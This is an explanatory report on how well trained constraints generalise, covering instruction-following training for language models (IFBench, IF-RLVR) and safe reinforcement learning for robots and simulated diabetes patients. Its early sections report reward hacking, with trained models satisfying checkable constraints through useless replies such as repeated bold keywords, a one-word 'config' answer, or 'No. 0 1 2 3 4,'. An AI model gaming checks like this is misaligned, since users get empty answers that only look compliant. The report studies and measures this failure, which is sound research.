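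However, that accuracy covers all of IFEval, and most of IFEval tests categories that remained in the training data. If letter case made up a tenth of the test, a 20-point fall on case constraints would lower the total by only two points. The starting scores may also explain why removing some categories did more damage than removing others. TÜLU-DPO already met 94.2 per cent of the format constraints before IF-RLVR, and full training added only five points. Length and keywords, whose removal did the most damage, are also the two categories in which full training helps most. The results would look much the same if practice in one category did nothing for any other. To find out whether it helps, the researchers would need to report the score on the removed category before and after training.

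### New combinations

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the maximum number of constraints in each training prompt from one to six. Models that trained on more constraints at once did better on both IFEval and IFBench. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, but training with up to five or six still gave better results than training with up to three.

This experiment shows that training on combinations helps, but it doesn't show whether a model can handle a combination absent from its training, because the researchers held out no particular pairs. The 54 training templates form 1,431 pairs. If the 60,000 prompts, each with one to six constraints, were drawn evenly, each pair would occur about 245 times on average. The training therefore probably covers every compatible pair in IFEval.

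Only the model trained on one constraint at a time is tested on new combinations of familiar types, and its overall IFEval score also includes prompts with a single constraint. For the same number of prompts, it trains on fewer constraints, one per prompt compared with an average of 3.5 for a model whose prompts have one to six. A clean test would hold out a set of pairs, as in the robot example, and train each model on the same total number of constraints.

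### What the training did to the answers

After IF-RLVR, TÜLU-DPO's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge replies to ordinary requests, but barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One over-trained model was asked to find the most profitable price for a shop's potted plants, include certain keywords and highlight parts of the answer. It filled its reply with the keywords in bold, repeated over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

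Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second model that rated the whole reply. A reply that met at least one constraint gained a point if its rating was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30 per cent. Most of the improvement on new types was lost, although this run lasted 1,100 steps and longer training might have restored some of it.

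Later work suggests that poor answers account for much of the original gain. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training data on TÜLU-DPO and on two smaller models, the smaller ones both with and without a reasoning mode. Average IFBench scores rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, close to the original result, but the average quality of the answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. One trained model replied only "config" when a user asked what a piece of code did and told it not to repeat any word more than five times.

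Yoon and colleagues then changed the reward to favour replies that would also be plausible answers to the request without its constraint. They measured plausibility by the probability that the original model assigns to the reply, and capped that probability because rewarding high probability alone produced repetitive text. With this change, quality stayed at 4.6 and the IFBench score rose to 34.6. The gain on new types was therefore about 8 points when answer quality was maintained, compared with about 18 when it was allowed to fall.

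The damage also shows up on constraints that a simple program can't check. Yoon and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks that include criteria for content. Models trained with plain IF-RLVR beat their starting versions on only 14 of 45 measures. On ComplexBench, one of the three, TÜLU-DPO's score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4 per cent, but its score for useful and factual answers fell from 58.9 to 50.0 per cent.

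*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on IFTrain. The model gained 16.0 points on IFBench and lost 0.8 on ComplexBench, while its median reply on validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. The researchers also trained the model on document-writing tasks whose reward includes criteria for what each section must contain. Replies no longer collapsed, and the model gained 39.9 points on new tasks of the same kind. It gained only 0.8 points on IFBench and 0.3 on ComplexBench, so the better reward prevented the damage but produced little transfer to other benchmarks.

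### IFBench in late 2026

When IFBench came out, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent. In November 2026, the top score on the *IFBench Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was 83.3 per cent, for Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed IFBench from its overall index in June because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. That month, the index's top models were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the models with the best IFBench scores were not the ones that were strongest overall.

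Artificial Analysis checks replies by rule, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a useless answer can pass. Yoon and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when required to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The reply passed the check but scored 2 out of 10 for quality, while the model's answer without the constraint scored 9.33. Among the leading models the researchers compared, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers.

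Developers now train on similar constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts with several constraints that code can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Its developers tracked IFBench scores during that stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on constraints "in the style of" both IFEval and IFBench and checking both scores every 50 steps. If developers use those checks to decide when to stop or which settings to keep, the test has influenced the training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still calls IFBench held out and reports a gain of 24.7 per cent after training on constraints checked by programs and a judge model.

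Researchers who control all the constraint training can still use IFBench, apart from the near-copies, to test new types. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) does this with models trained on IFTrain. For a commercial model, a score of 83 per cent shows that it can meet these constraints, but not that they were new to it. Showing that the constraints were new would require a list of those in its training, or new test templates.

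### Using the results for safety rules

The study's design can also be used to study refusals. A developer can keep the test fixed and change only the training, as in the experiment on value ranges, and report the score on a missing category separately. Empty answers are a problem here too. Like the robot that avoids every object, a model that answers "config" satisfies its constraint without doing the task, so a safety test needs to measure useful work as well as violations.

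The size of the gains does not carry over to safety rules. Every IFBench prompt states its constraint, so the model never has to recognise that an unstated rule applies, as it must with a trained refusal. The IFBench user also wants the constraint met, whereas safety rules often forbid what the user asks for, and some users rephrase a request until the model complies. Experiments on safety rules would be needed to show whether practice with stated, harmless constraints helps in those conditions.

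Such experiments will also need a person or another model to judge replies, because no short program can decide whether a reply amounts to legal advice. Training can then reward replies that pass only because the judge made a mistake. The judge that Goldstein and colleagues used for content criteria had an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

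Another difference is that the reward used by Pyatkin and colleagues gives partial credit. A reply that meets four constraints and breaks one still earns most of the points, which makes little sense if the broken one protects somebody from harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a stricter reward for conversations over several turns, given only when a reply meets every active constraint. That fits safety rules better, but the model learns less from it when its replies rarely meet every constraint, so the effect on new combinations would have to be measured.

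## Testing new values of a known constraint

If the table-clearing robot has practised keeping two centimetres from mugs and an owner asks for ten, the developer can retrain it. Alternatively, the developer can make the clearance an input that the control policy receives along with the camera image, and vary it from episode to episode during training. The owner can then enter ten at test time without changing the network. Such a policy is called a constraint-conditioned control policy and is written $\pi(a \mid s, d)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the constraint has the value $d$. A safety filter can take such an input too.

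The user can change only what the input expresses, which in constrained reinforcement learning is usually the cost budget. With a budget input, an owner could allow one mug contact in fifty episodes instead of one in twenty. The owner couldn't widen the clearance, because the clearance is part of the fixed cost function. According to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods that learn safe behaviour from recorded data fix even the budget before training.

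### Conditioning on a cost budget

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCPO, an early method for training reinforcement learning agents to follow budgets they did not train on. With the obvious approach of appending the budget to the state and training as usual, an agent trained at only three budgets has little information about how to act at the others, and gathering experience at every budget takes a lot of interaction with the environment. CCPO adds two components to address this.

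The first, versatile value estimation, predicts the total reward and the total cost that will follow an action. It splits each prediction into two parts:

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(d).$$

The list of numbers $\psi(s,a)$ describes the situation and the action, while $z(d)$ depends only on the budget. The agent can therefore apply what it learns about situations to every budget, and it only has to estimate $z$ for budgets it never trained on.

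The second component, conditioned variational inference, uses these predictions to work out how the agent should act at any budget:

$$q(a \mid s,d) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid d) - \lambda_d\, Q_c(s,a \mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted reward and cost, $\lambda_d$ is the penalty weight on cost, and $\eta_d$ controls how far the new behaviour may move from the old. Solving a small optimization problem gives $\lambda_d$ and $\eta_d$ for each budget, and $\lambda_d$ is generally high when the budget is tight. The control policy then learns to imitate $q$ by supervised learning.

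Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the expected cost can exceed an unseen budget:

$$\text{expected cost} - d \;\le\; \frac{c_\alpha\, B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}\; \sigma K \sqrt{M}.$$

$N$ is the number of budgets at which agents gathered data, so more budgets mean a smaller possible violation. The proof assumes that the split above is exact and that a polynomial of degree $p$ in the budget approximates $z$, with errors of size $\sigma$. $K$ and $M$ are the size and number of the features in $\psi$, $c_\alpha$ sets the confidence level, and $B$ and $\beta$ depend on $p$. The result covers only budgets within an interval across which the training budgets are evenly spaced. A developer can't observe $\sigma$ directly, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for predicting its size.

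Agents gathered data at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and the researchers tested every multiple of five from 10 to 70. Simulated robots had to run or circle quickly without leaving a safe region or, in some tasks, exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the average cost above the budget at the ten unseen values, counting episodes within budget as zero. One alternative appends the budget to the state, and the other blends two control policies, each trained for a single budget.

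| Task | CCPO | Budget appended to the state (SAC-Lag) | Blend of two control policies (TRPO-Lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO came closest to staying within the budget in four of these five comparisons. On the ant, blending came closer but earned less reward than CCPO (605 against 660). For the circling drone, removing the first component raised the excess cost from 0.47 to 7.74, and removing the second raised it to 2.73.

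The ten budgets are "unseen" in the sense that no agent gathered data at them, but CCPO's second component computes training targets for budgets other than 20, 40 and 60. The version with the appended budget trained only on those three. The average also combines results for six unseen budgets that lie between trained ones, which test interpolation, and four that lie outside the trained range (10, 15, 65 and 70), which test extrapolation. A method could do well on the six and badly at 10, where a mistake matters most, and still have a respectable average.

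### Learning to follow a budget from recorded data

When practice is dangerous, developers train on recorded behaviour instead. The Constrained Decision Transformer, another method from 2023, learns to predict the next action from recent states and actions, the total reward still to come and the total cost still to come. At test time, the user sets both totals, and the software subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs. Because the recordings contain many cost totals, a single model can accept many cost limits.

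But the user has to choose a reward target as well as a budget, and the two may be incompatible. If the user asks for a very high reward on a very small budget, the model doesn't prioritize the budget. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two "goal functions" to deal with this. One estimates the highest reward that the recorded data support within the budget, and the other estimates the cost that goes with that reward. The control policy then aims for these estimates. The reward estimate is a weighted average in which outcomes above the estimate count four times as much as outcomes below it, to avoid basing the target on a few lucky recordings.

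Liu and colleagues tested tight budgets, at 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the highest cost in the recordings, and loose ones, at 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The averages below cover eight tasks from the benchmark Bullet-Safety-Gym. A cost above 1 means the agent exceeded its budget, and a reward of 1 matches the reward of the best recorded run.

| Method | Tight: reward | Tight: cost ÷ budget | Loose: reward | Loose: cost ÷ budget |
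|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The older method exceeded the budget when it was tight and left about a quarter of it unused when it was loose. GAS stayed within the tight budgets with almost the same reward and earned more under the loose ones. In some harder tasks, safety required giving up more reward. On one car task from the benchmark Safety-Gymnasium, GAS reduced the cost from 2.25 times the tight budget to 0.62 times, but its reward fell from 0.71 to 0.56. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which conditions a safety value function on the budget, reports a larger loss of reward. In a button-pressing task, its deterministic version had a cost of 0.97 and a reward of 0.16, compared with 1.68 and 0.53 for the Constrained Decision Transformer.

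The GAS results are good evidence that one control policy can follow an adjustable budget, but weaker evidence that it can follow new values, because Liu and colleagues did not hold out any range of budgets from training. All the tested budgets lie within the range of the recorded costs, and training pairs each recording with random budgets between its own cost and the maximum. To test a budget of 50 as new, they would have to exclude budgets near 50 from the random draw and remove recordings with costs near 50.

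Reward targets also complicate these tests. Liu and colleagues list a separate target for each task and budget, such as 370 for the circling car at the tightest budget and 480 at the loosest. If testers choose such targets after seeing how the agent behaves at each budget, they give it help that an ordinary user couldn't. GAS appears to need little such tuning. With the budget at 20 per cent, it stayed safe as the researchers raised the reward target, whereas a version without the random pairing was safe only for a narrow range of targets.

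### Changing several budgets at once

An agent may have to stay within several budgets, and an owner may want to change them together. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, tested this with simulated robots that had one budget for collisions or leaving the permitted area, another for moving too fast and a third for moving too slowly. For each constraint, a separate network predicts how much reward the robot can earn within that budget. Another network weights and combines these predictions into a single reward target, and a sequence model chooses actions based on the target and the remaining budgets.

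To measure how new a set of budgets is, Ni and colleagues compare it with the nearest trained set:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_N^2}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of constraints and $r_i$ is the change in the budget for constraint $i$ as a fraction of its trained value. They call a shift slight up to $D = 0.05$, moderate up to 0.10 and severe up to 0.15.

The main test covers nine tasks, and all its unseen budgets come from the slight-shift region. The score is the highest of the three cost-to-budget ratios. CORMA averaged 0.97 and stayed below 1 in all nine tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer, extended to several budgets, averaged 1.85 and exceeded 1 in every task, though its reward was slightly higher (85.2 out of 100, against 82.4 for CORMA).

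These shifts are small. If all three trained budgets are 20, a slight shift could move them all to 19 or 21, or move one to between about 18.3 and 21.7 and leave the others unchanged. In the CCPO experiments, by contrast, the lowest budget tested was half the lowest trained one. Shifts can also loosen the budgets, which makes the task easier. That may help explain why CORMA exceeded a budget in four of 15 trained sets of three budgets, by up to 9 per cent, but in none of the nine tests on unseen sets. Ni and colleagues tested moderate and severe shifts on one drone task, where CORMA stayed within all three budgets.

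The small shifts do expose a weakness in the older method. On the three circling tasks, its worst cost averaged 1.35 times the budget for trained sets and 1.98 times for slightly shifted ones. If the robot behaved as before, tightening one budget by about 9 per cent, the most the region allows, would raise 1.35 to only about 1.48. The robot's behaviour must therefore have become worse, unless the shifted sets started from much tighter budgets.

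Ni and colleagues' test of "unseen safety-budget combinations" is a test of new values, because the robots had trained with the same three cost functions, imposed together, and only the limits changed. A limit on contact force would be a new type, and CORMA has neither an input nor a prediction network for it. A budget input can't express a change to an existing cost function either. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, handle such changes by storing what the agent has learned about costs in a single matrix of weights. They can update this matrix quickly, but the update is still retraining.

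### A constraint given as a picture

AnySafe, the filter by Agrawal and colleagues, lets the user change what counts as failure by supplying a photograph of an unwanted outcome. It uses a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. The same network turns the user's photograph into a latent state $z_c$. The filter is meant to keep the robot's own latent state $z$ from becoming too similar to $z_c$.

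The raw latent states are a poor basis for comparison because they record much that has nothing to do with the failure. A car in the forbidden spot is in the wrong place whichever way it faces. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network, the projector, on pairs of images labelled with the distance between the positions they show. It maps $z$ to a new list $\tilde z$ in which similar positions get similar numbers. The failure measure is

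$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

which is low when the two scenes are alike. A state belongs to the failure set if $\ell$ is at or below a threshold $\delta$.

Agrawal and colleagues then choose $\delta$ to match what a person would call a failure. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. They collect pairs of images that count as the same failure, such as two positions within half a metre of each other, and calculate $\ell$ for each pair. With 999 such pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, $\delta$ is the 900th smallest value of $\ell$. A new matching pair will then fall inside the failure set at least 90 per cent of the time, if it comes from the same source as these pairs.

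The filter also needs the value function from the first section, written $V(z; z_c)$ here because it takes the photograph as an extra input. Agrawal and colleagues train it entirely on the world model's predictions. For each practice run, they draw a random image from the recorded data and treat it as the failure to avoid, so one value function covers many possible constraints. At test time, the filter allows an action if $V$ for the predicted next state is above $\delta$ and otherwise substitutes an action from a learned fallback policy.

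The threshold can change without retraining. Subtracting a constant from $\ell$ everywhere lowers $V$ by the same constant, because the minimum and maximum in the formula for $V$ preserve the shift. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for a perfectly learned value function. In practice, the learned function contains errors. The conformal guarantee covers only how often the system recognises a failure state, so it doesn't cover these errors or how often the robot avoids failure.

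The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. From 250 starting positions where it was possible to stay safe, the car stayed out of the forbidden region in 92.4 per cent of runs. With a filter built for one fixed region, it did so in 90.8 per cent, though the researchers scored that filter only on that region. Without the projector, the first filter's rate fell to 83.6 per cent. When the researchers calibrated the threshold for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. The averages followed the settings closely, but the car still entered the forbidden region in 8 to 12 per cent of runs.

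Variety in training helped, as it did with the sentence limits in the study by Pyatkin and colleagues. One version was trained on only nine representative constraints and, at test time, used whichever was nearest to the user's image. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe states, averaged over the two groups, was 84.5 per cent, compared with 94.2 per cent for the full version. The nine-constraint version rounds each request to a trained value, so the result doesn't show how well a network trained on nine constraints would interpolate between them.

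On a real robot arm, a person steered a brush to sweep small objects across a table while the filter kept them out of the region in the photograph. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps aimed close to forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the objects came closer than the threshold less than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region of the table. They tested all four on a region between the second and the third, and only AnySafe identified the danger there.

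The middle region was new to the fixed filters but may not have been new to AnySafe, because its practice constraints came from images of objects in many positions. Testing interpolation would require removing every image with objects in that region from the practice constraints. Those images could stay in the world model's training data, since the robot still has to predict what happens there.

### Running the test and reading the curve

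In the design for the table-clearing robot, the held-out clearances were four, seven and ten centimetres. If the ten possible values run from one to ten, the largest trained clearance is nine. Four and seven then test interpolation, and ten is only one centimetre above the trained range. The designer should add at least one value well above that range, such as 14, and include the trained values for comparison. The scenes, objects and task stay the same throughout, and any other input, such as a reward target, follows a rule fixed in advance.

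The test values have to suit the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that when researchers set a budget of 20 for every task in a benchmark, all the methods earned almost no reward in the pushing and button-pressing tasks, so the results could not be used to compare them. Setting budgets as a percentage of each task's highest recorded cost, as in the GAS experiments, reduces this problem.

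The results belong on two graphs with the requested value along the bottom. The first shows what the robot did, with a diagonal line where the measured value equals the requested one. The second shows how much of the task it completed, alongside a ceiling robot that trained on all the tested values. Suppose the graphs contain these points:

| Requested clearance | Position in trained range | Average closest approach | Trials with a violation | Tables cleared | Cleared by ceiling robot |
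|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | trained | 2.9 cm | 4% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 cm | inside, held out | 4.8 cm | 6% | 92% | 93% |
| 7 cm | inside, held out | 11.0 cm | 1% | 60% | 88% |
| 9 cm | edge, trained | 9.9 cm | 6% | 82% | 84% |
| 10 cm | just beyond | 10.1 cm | 41% | 82% | 81% |
| 14 cm | well beyond | 10.0 cm | 97% | 82% | 70% |

At four centimetres the robot interpolates well. At seven it is too cautious, staying 11 centimetres away and clearing far fewer tables than the ceiling robot. This point is well above the diagonal on the first graph and well below the ceiling robot's curve on the second. Beyond nine centimetres the first curve goes flat because the robot treats every larger request as about ten. At 14 the point is far below the diagonal, and the robot clears more tables than the ceiling robot because it gets closer than the limit allows, which is often the reason for a task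 score above the ceiling.

For a cost budget, the first graph is read in reverse. Points above the diagonal are violations, and points below it may show caution. A low cost alone doesn't prove excessive caution, since some tasks don't require the agent to use its budget. In the GAS experiments, the running car used only 19 per cent of its tight budgets and still earned 0.99 of the best recorded reward, so its low cost doesn't show excessive caution. The Constrained Decision Transformer was too cautious in the running drone task, where it used 48 per cent of the loose budgets and earned 0.70, while GAS earned 0.89 within the same budgets.

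A curve that is flat across the whole range means the agent ignores the setting. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FISOR, a method for strict safety, earned the same average reward under tight and loose budgets in each of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. It was very safe, with an average cost of 0.03 times the budget, but it earned only 0.36 of the best reward, and a user could not increase that by loosening the budget.

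If an agent stops adjusting to the budget outside its trained range, this is dangerous only when the new budget is stricter. An agent that treats a budget of 70 as 60 leaves some of its allowance unused, while one that treats 10 as 20 may incur twice the allowed cost. Results for budgets above and below the trained range should therefore be reported separately. If no violation is acceptable, the budget to test is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive budget "effectively permits some violations" and builds in an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. Cost can't be divided by a budget of zero, so the designer has to report the violation rate itself.

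Even with a positive budget, the average doesn't show how often individual episodes break the limit. With a ten-centimetre limit, the robot's average closest approach was above the limit, yet it broke the limit in 41 per cent of trials. Many of CORMA's episodes could likewise have gone over budget despite its average of 0.97. The graph should show the share of episodes that break the limit at each value.

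When there are several adjustable values, each can be within its trained range while their combination is outside what the robot trained on. Suppose the robot trained with small clearances at high speed limits and large clearances at low ones. Testing it with a large clearance and a high speed limit is then extrapolation. Plotting the trained and test combinations together before the test shows where this happens.

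## Testing the same constraint in new settings

A constraint can stay the same as it was in training while the setting changes. For example, the owner of the table-clearing robot may still want it to stay at least two centimetres away from mugs when it is loading a dishwasher or has been fitted with a heavier arm. Similarly, doctors may aim for the same blood glucose range in two patients, even though the same dose of insulin affects each of them differently.

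### New patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients. An agent sees a patient's glucose readings, recent insulin and meals, then recommends meals and extra doses of insulin, which the patient might not take. It can't observe how strongly insulin acts on the patient or how fast the patient's body absorbs and clears it.

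The main measure is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A risk index also penalises high and low glucose, with more weight on lows because they become dangerous faster. The training targets were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5.

The researchers compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three forms of diabetes (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). In each of the nine combinations, they trained each algorithm on one patient and then tested it on nine others without further training.

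| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
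| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, did about equally badly on the training and new patients, so a small generalization gap is a good sign only when the algorithm also does well on the training patients.

Episode length changed along with the patient, from one day in training to seven in the tests, so the gap in scores isolates the effect of the patient only if both scores cover the same number of days. The new patients might also be harder to treat, and the study has no model trained on them for comparison.

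### Adding a shield at test time

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a safety filter that adjusts the agent's choices without retraining it. The shield relies on a forecasting model that has learned several typical patterns of glucose change. For each patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits that patient's own data:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert Gw - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

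$G$ contains the changes that each pattern predicts, $y$ the changes that occurred, and $w$ the weight on each pattern. The last term penalizes extreme weights. The model uses these weights to forecast the glucose that would follow each candidate dose and meal.

The shield's response depends on the current glucose reading. Below 60 mg/dL, it requires carbohydrates and blocks insulin. At 80 or above, it lowers the probability of any action forecast to take glucose below 80 or above a limit set somewhat under 180. Between 60 and 80, it does not intervene, because small errors in this range made it repeatedly recommend emergency carbohydrates.

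The ten-point margin between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 allows for forecast error. If the forecast overestimates glucose by at most ten points with probability $1-\alpha$, an action whose forecast stays at 80 or above will keep the true value at 70 or above with at least that probability. This guarantee requires the forecasts to be that accurate for the new patient, and they may be less accurate because the patient is new. It also doesn't cover actions that the shield makes less likely but doesn't block, since the agent can still choose them.

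The shield raised time in range for most algorithms, by amounts that depended heavily on the form of diabetes.

| New patients | Gain for CPO (points) | Gain for PPO-Lag (points) | Average gain, all eight algorithms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.7 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Type 2, pump | 13.5 | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Type 2, no pump | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The study's headline gain of 13 to 14 per cent for strong algorithms therefore applies only to type 2 patients with pumps. In that group, CPO kept patients in range 95 per cent of the time with the shield, but only about 82 per cent without it. Since the shielded agent treated these patients well, the difficulty of treating them can't alone explain the lower result.

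More time in range did not always mean steadier glucose. Among type 2 patients without pumps, the forecasting shield made glucose more variable for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield at all. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules could still outperform the forecasting shield when the underlying agent performed as poorly as PCPO, because the forecasting shield mostly chooses among actions the agent already favours.

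A shield can also widen its safety margin when its predictions get worse. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained simulated robots with hidden physical parameters such as gravity, mass and friction set between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the robots at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5. Their shield infers the current physics from recent movements and demands more room after poor predictions. They prove that the long-run violation rate is at most

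$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than the margin allows, which they set at 2 per cent, and $\bar\epsilon$ depends on how often the shield can't find a safe action. A robot that is already sliding towards an obstacle on a slippery floor may have no safe action left, however good the prediction.

The full method had few violations and high rewards under the new physics, even though the rival methods received the true physical parameters. However, the full method also changes training to steer the agent away from unsafe behaviour, and the tests added obstacles as well as changing the physics.

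### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

In these studies, engineers wrote the constraint down. A household robot might have to infer it by watching people work. If a person clearing the table never reaches into one corner, they may be avoiding a hot lamp, or there may just be no dishes there. The difference matters only when a new task gives the robot a reason to reach into that corner.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts the possible constraints on a grid of 25 squares. Each square is either allowed or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. Every square that a demonstrator crosses must be allowed, which leaves 256 possibilities after four demonstrations. If demonstrators always take the shortest permitted route, every shorter route must cross a forbidden square, and only three possibilities remain. No further task can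 distinguish these three, because no shorter route passes through just one of the two doubtful squares.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, apply similar reasoning to simulated robots with continuous movement. Their method trains a learner to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. It then revises the guess to penalise what the learner did but the demonstrator didn't, and repeats both steps. With only one task, the learned constraint can forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. With several tasks, one constraint has to fit all the demonstrations, so a place that demonstrators avoid in one task but cross in another counts as allowed.

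They tested this in a maze with ten tasks, in which a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The constraint learned from one task included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. This shows that training on varied tasks narrows the learned constraint, but because the learner had demonstrations of all ten tasks, it doesn't show that the robot would be safe on an eleventh.

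Kim and colleagues rely on proofs for unseen tasks. They show that a robot that recovers the constraint exactly can act safely on any task in the same environment, but exact recovery requires one demonstrator policy for every pair of state and action. A grid of 25 squares with eight possible moves therefore requires 200 policies. Each policy must be the best one permitted for its task, none can be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must be what prevents a higher reward on each task.

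A weaker guarantee needs less. It assumes that the training tasks and the new tasks come independently from the same distribution, that the true constraint is on a finite list of candidates, that demonstrators respect it on average, and that every candidate leaves some permitted way to act. The number of training tasks $K$ must be at least of the order of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

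where $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of candidates, $T$ the number of steps in a task and $\epsilon$ the permitted estimation error. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected violations exceed the demonstrators' by at most $(\bar\epsilon + 3\epsilon)T$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the error left by the repeated guessing. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers the average over new tasks, so the robot could still be unsafe on a rare one. It also doesn't extend to a different distribution of tasks, such as tidying a workshop after training on kitchen tables.

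### Moving an inferred constraint to another task or body

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested such transfers in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. They used a decision tree to put boxes around the speeds, accelerations and hazard distances in the demonstrations, and the learned rules forbid everything outside the boxes. They dropped rules that a learning agent hardly ever breaks, since these probably don't matter. They used two simulated robots, Point and Car, and the tasks were reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. In the table, the numbers in brackets are for rules learned from the same robot and task.

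| Rules learned from | Rules used for | Reward | Cost of true violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching | Point, pushing | 0.6 (0.6) | 54.5 (26.2) |
| Car, reaching | Car, pushing | 0.7 (0.5) | 48.7 (24.6) |
| Point, pushing | Point, reaching | 0.5 (13.9) | 4.5 (27.9) |
| Car, pushing | Car, reaching | 0.3 (15.1) | 14.4 (33.7) |
| Point, reaching | Car, reaching | 4.9 (15.1) | 35.1 (33.7) |
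| Car, reaching | Point, reaching | 12.2 (13.9) | 41.0 (27.9) |

Rules learned from reaching were too lenient for pushing and roughly doubled the penalties incurred for violations. Rules learned from pushing were too strict for reaching, so they reduced violations but the robots barely reached their goals. Some of this strictness may come from the poor pushing demonstrations, in which the robots earned little reward even with the true constraints.

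Moving the reaching rules between robots worked better, though not equally well in both directions. Point kept most of its reward with Car's rules but violated the true constraint more. When Car used Point's rules, its violations stayed about the same but it lost two thirds of its reward. Point's rules include limits on speed and acceleration as well as on distance from hazards, so a robot that moves differently may break them without being in danger.

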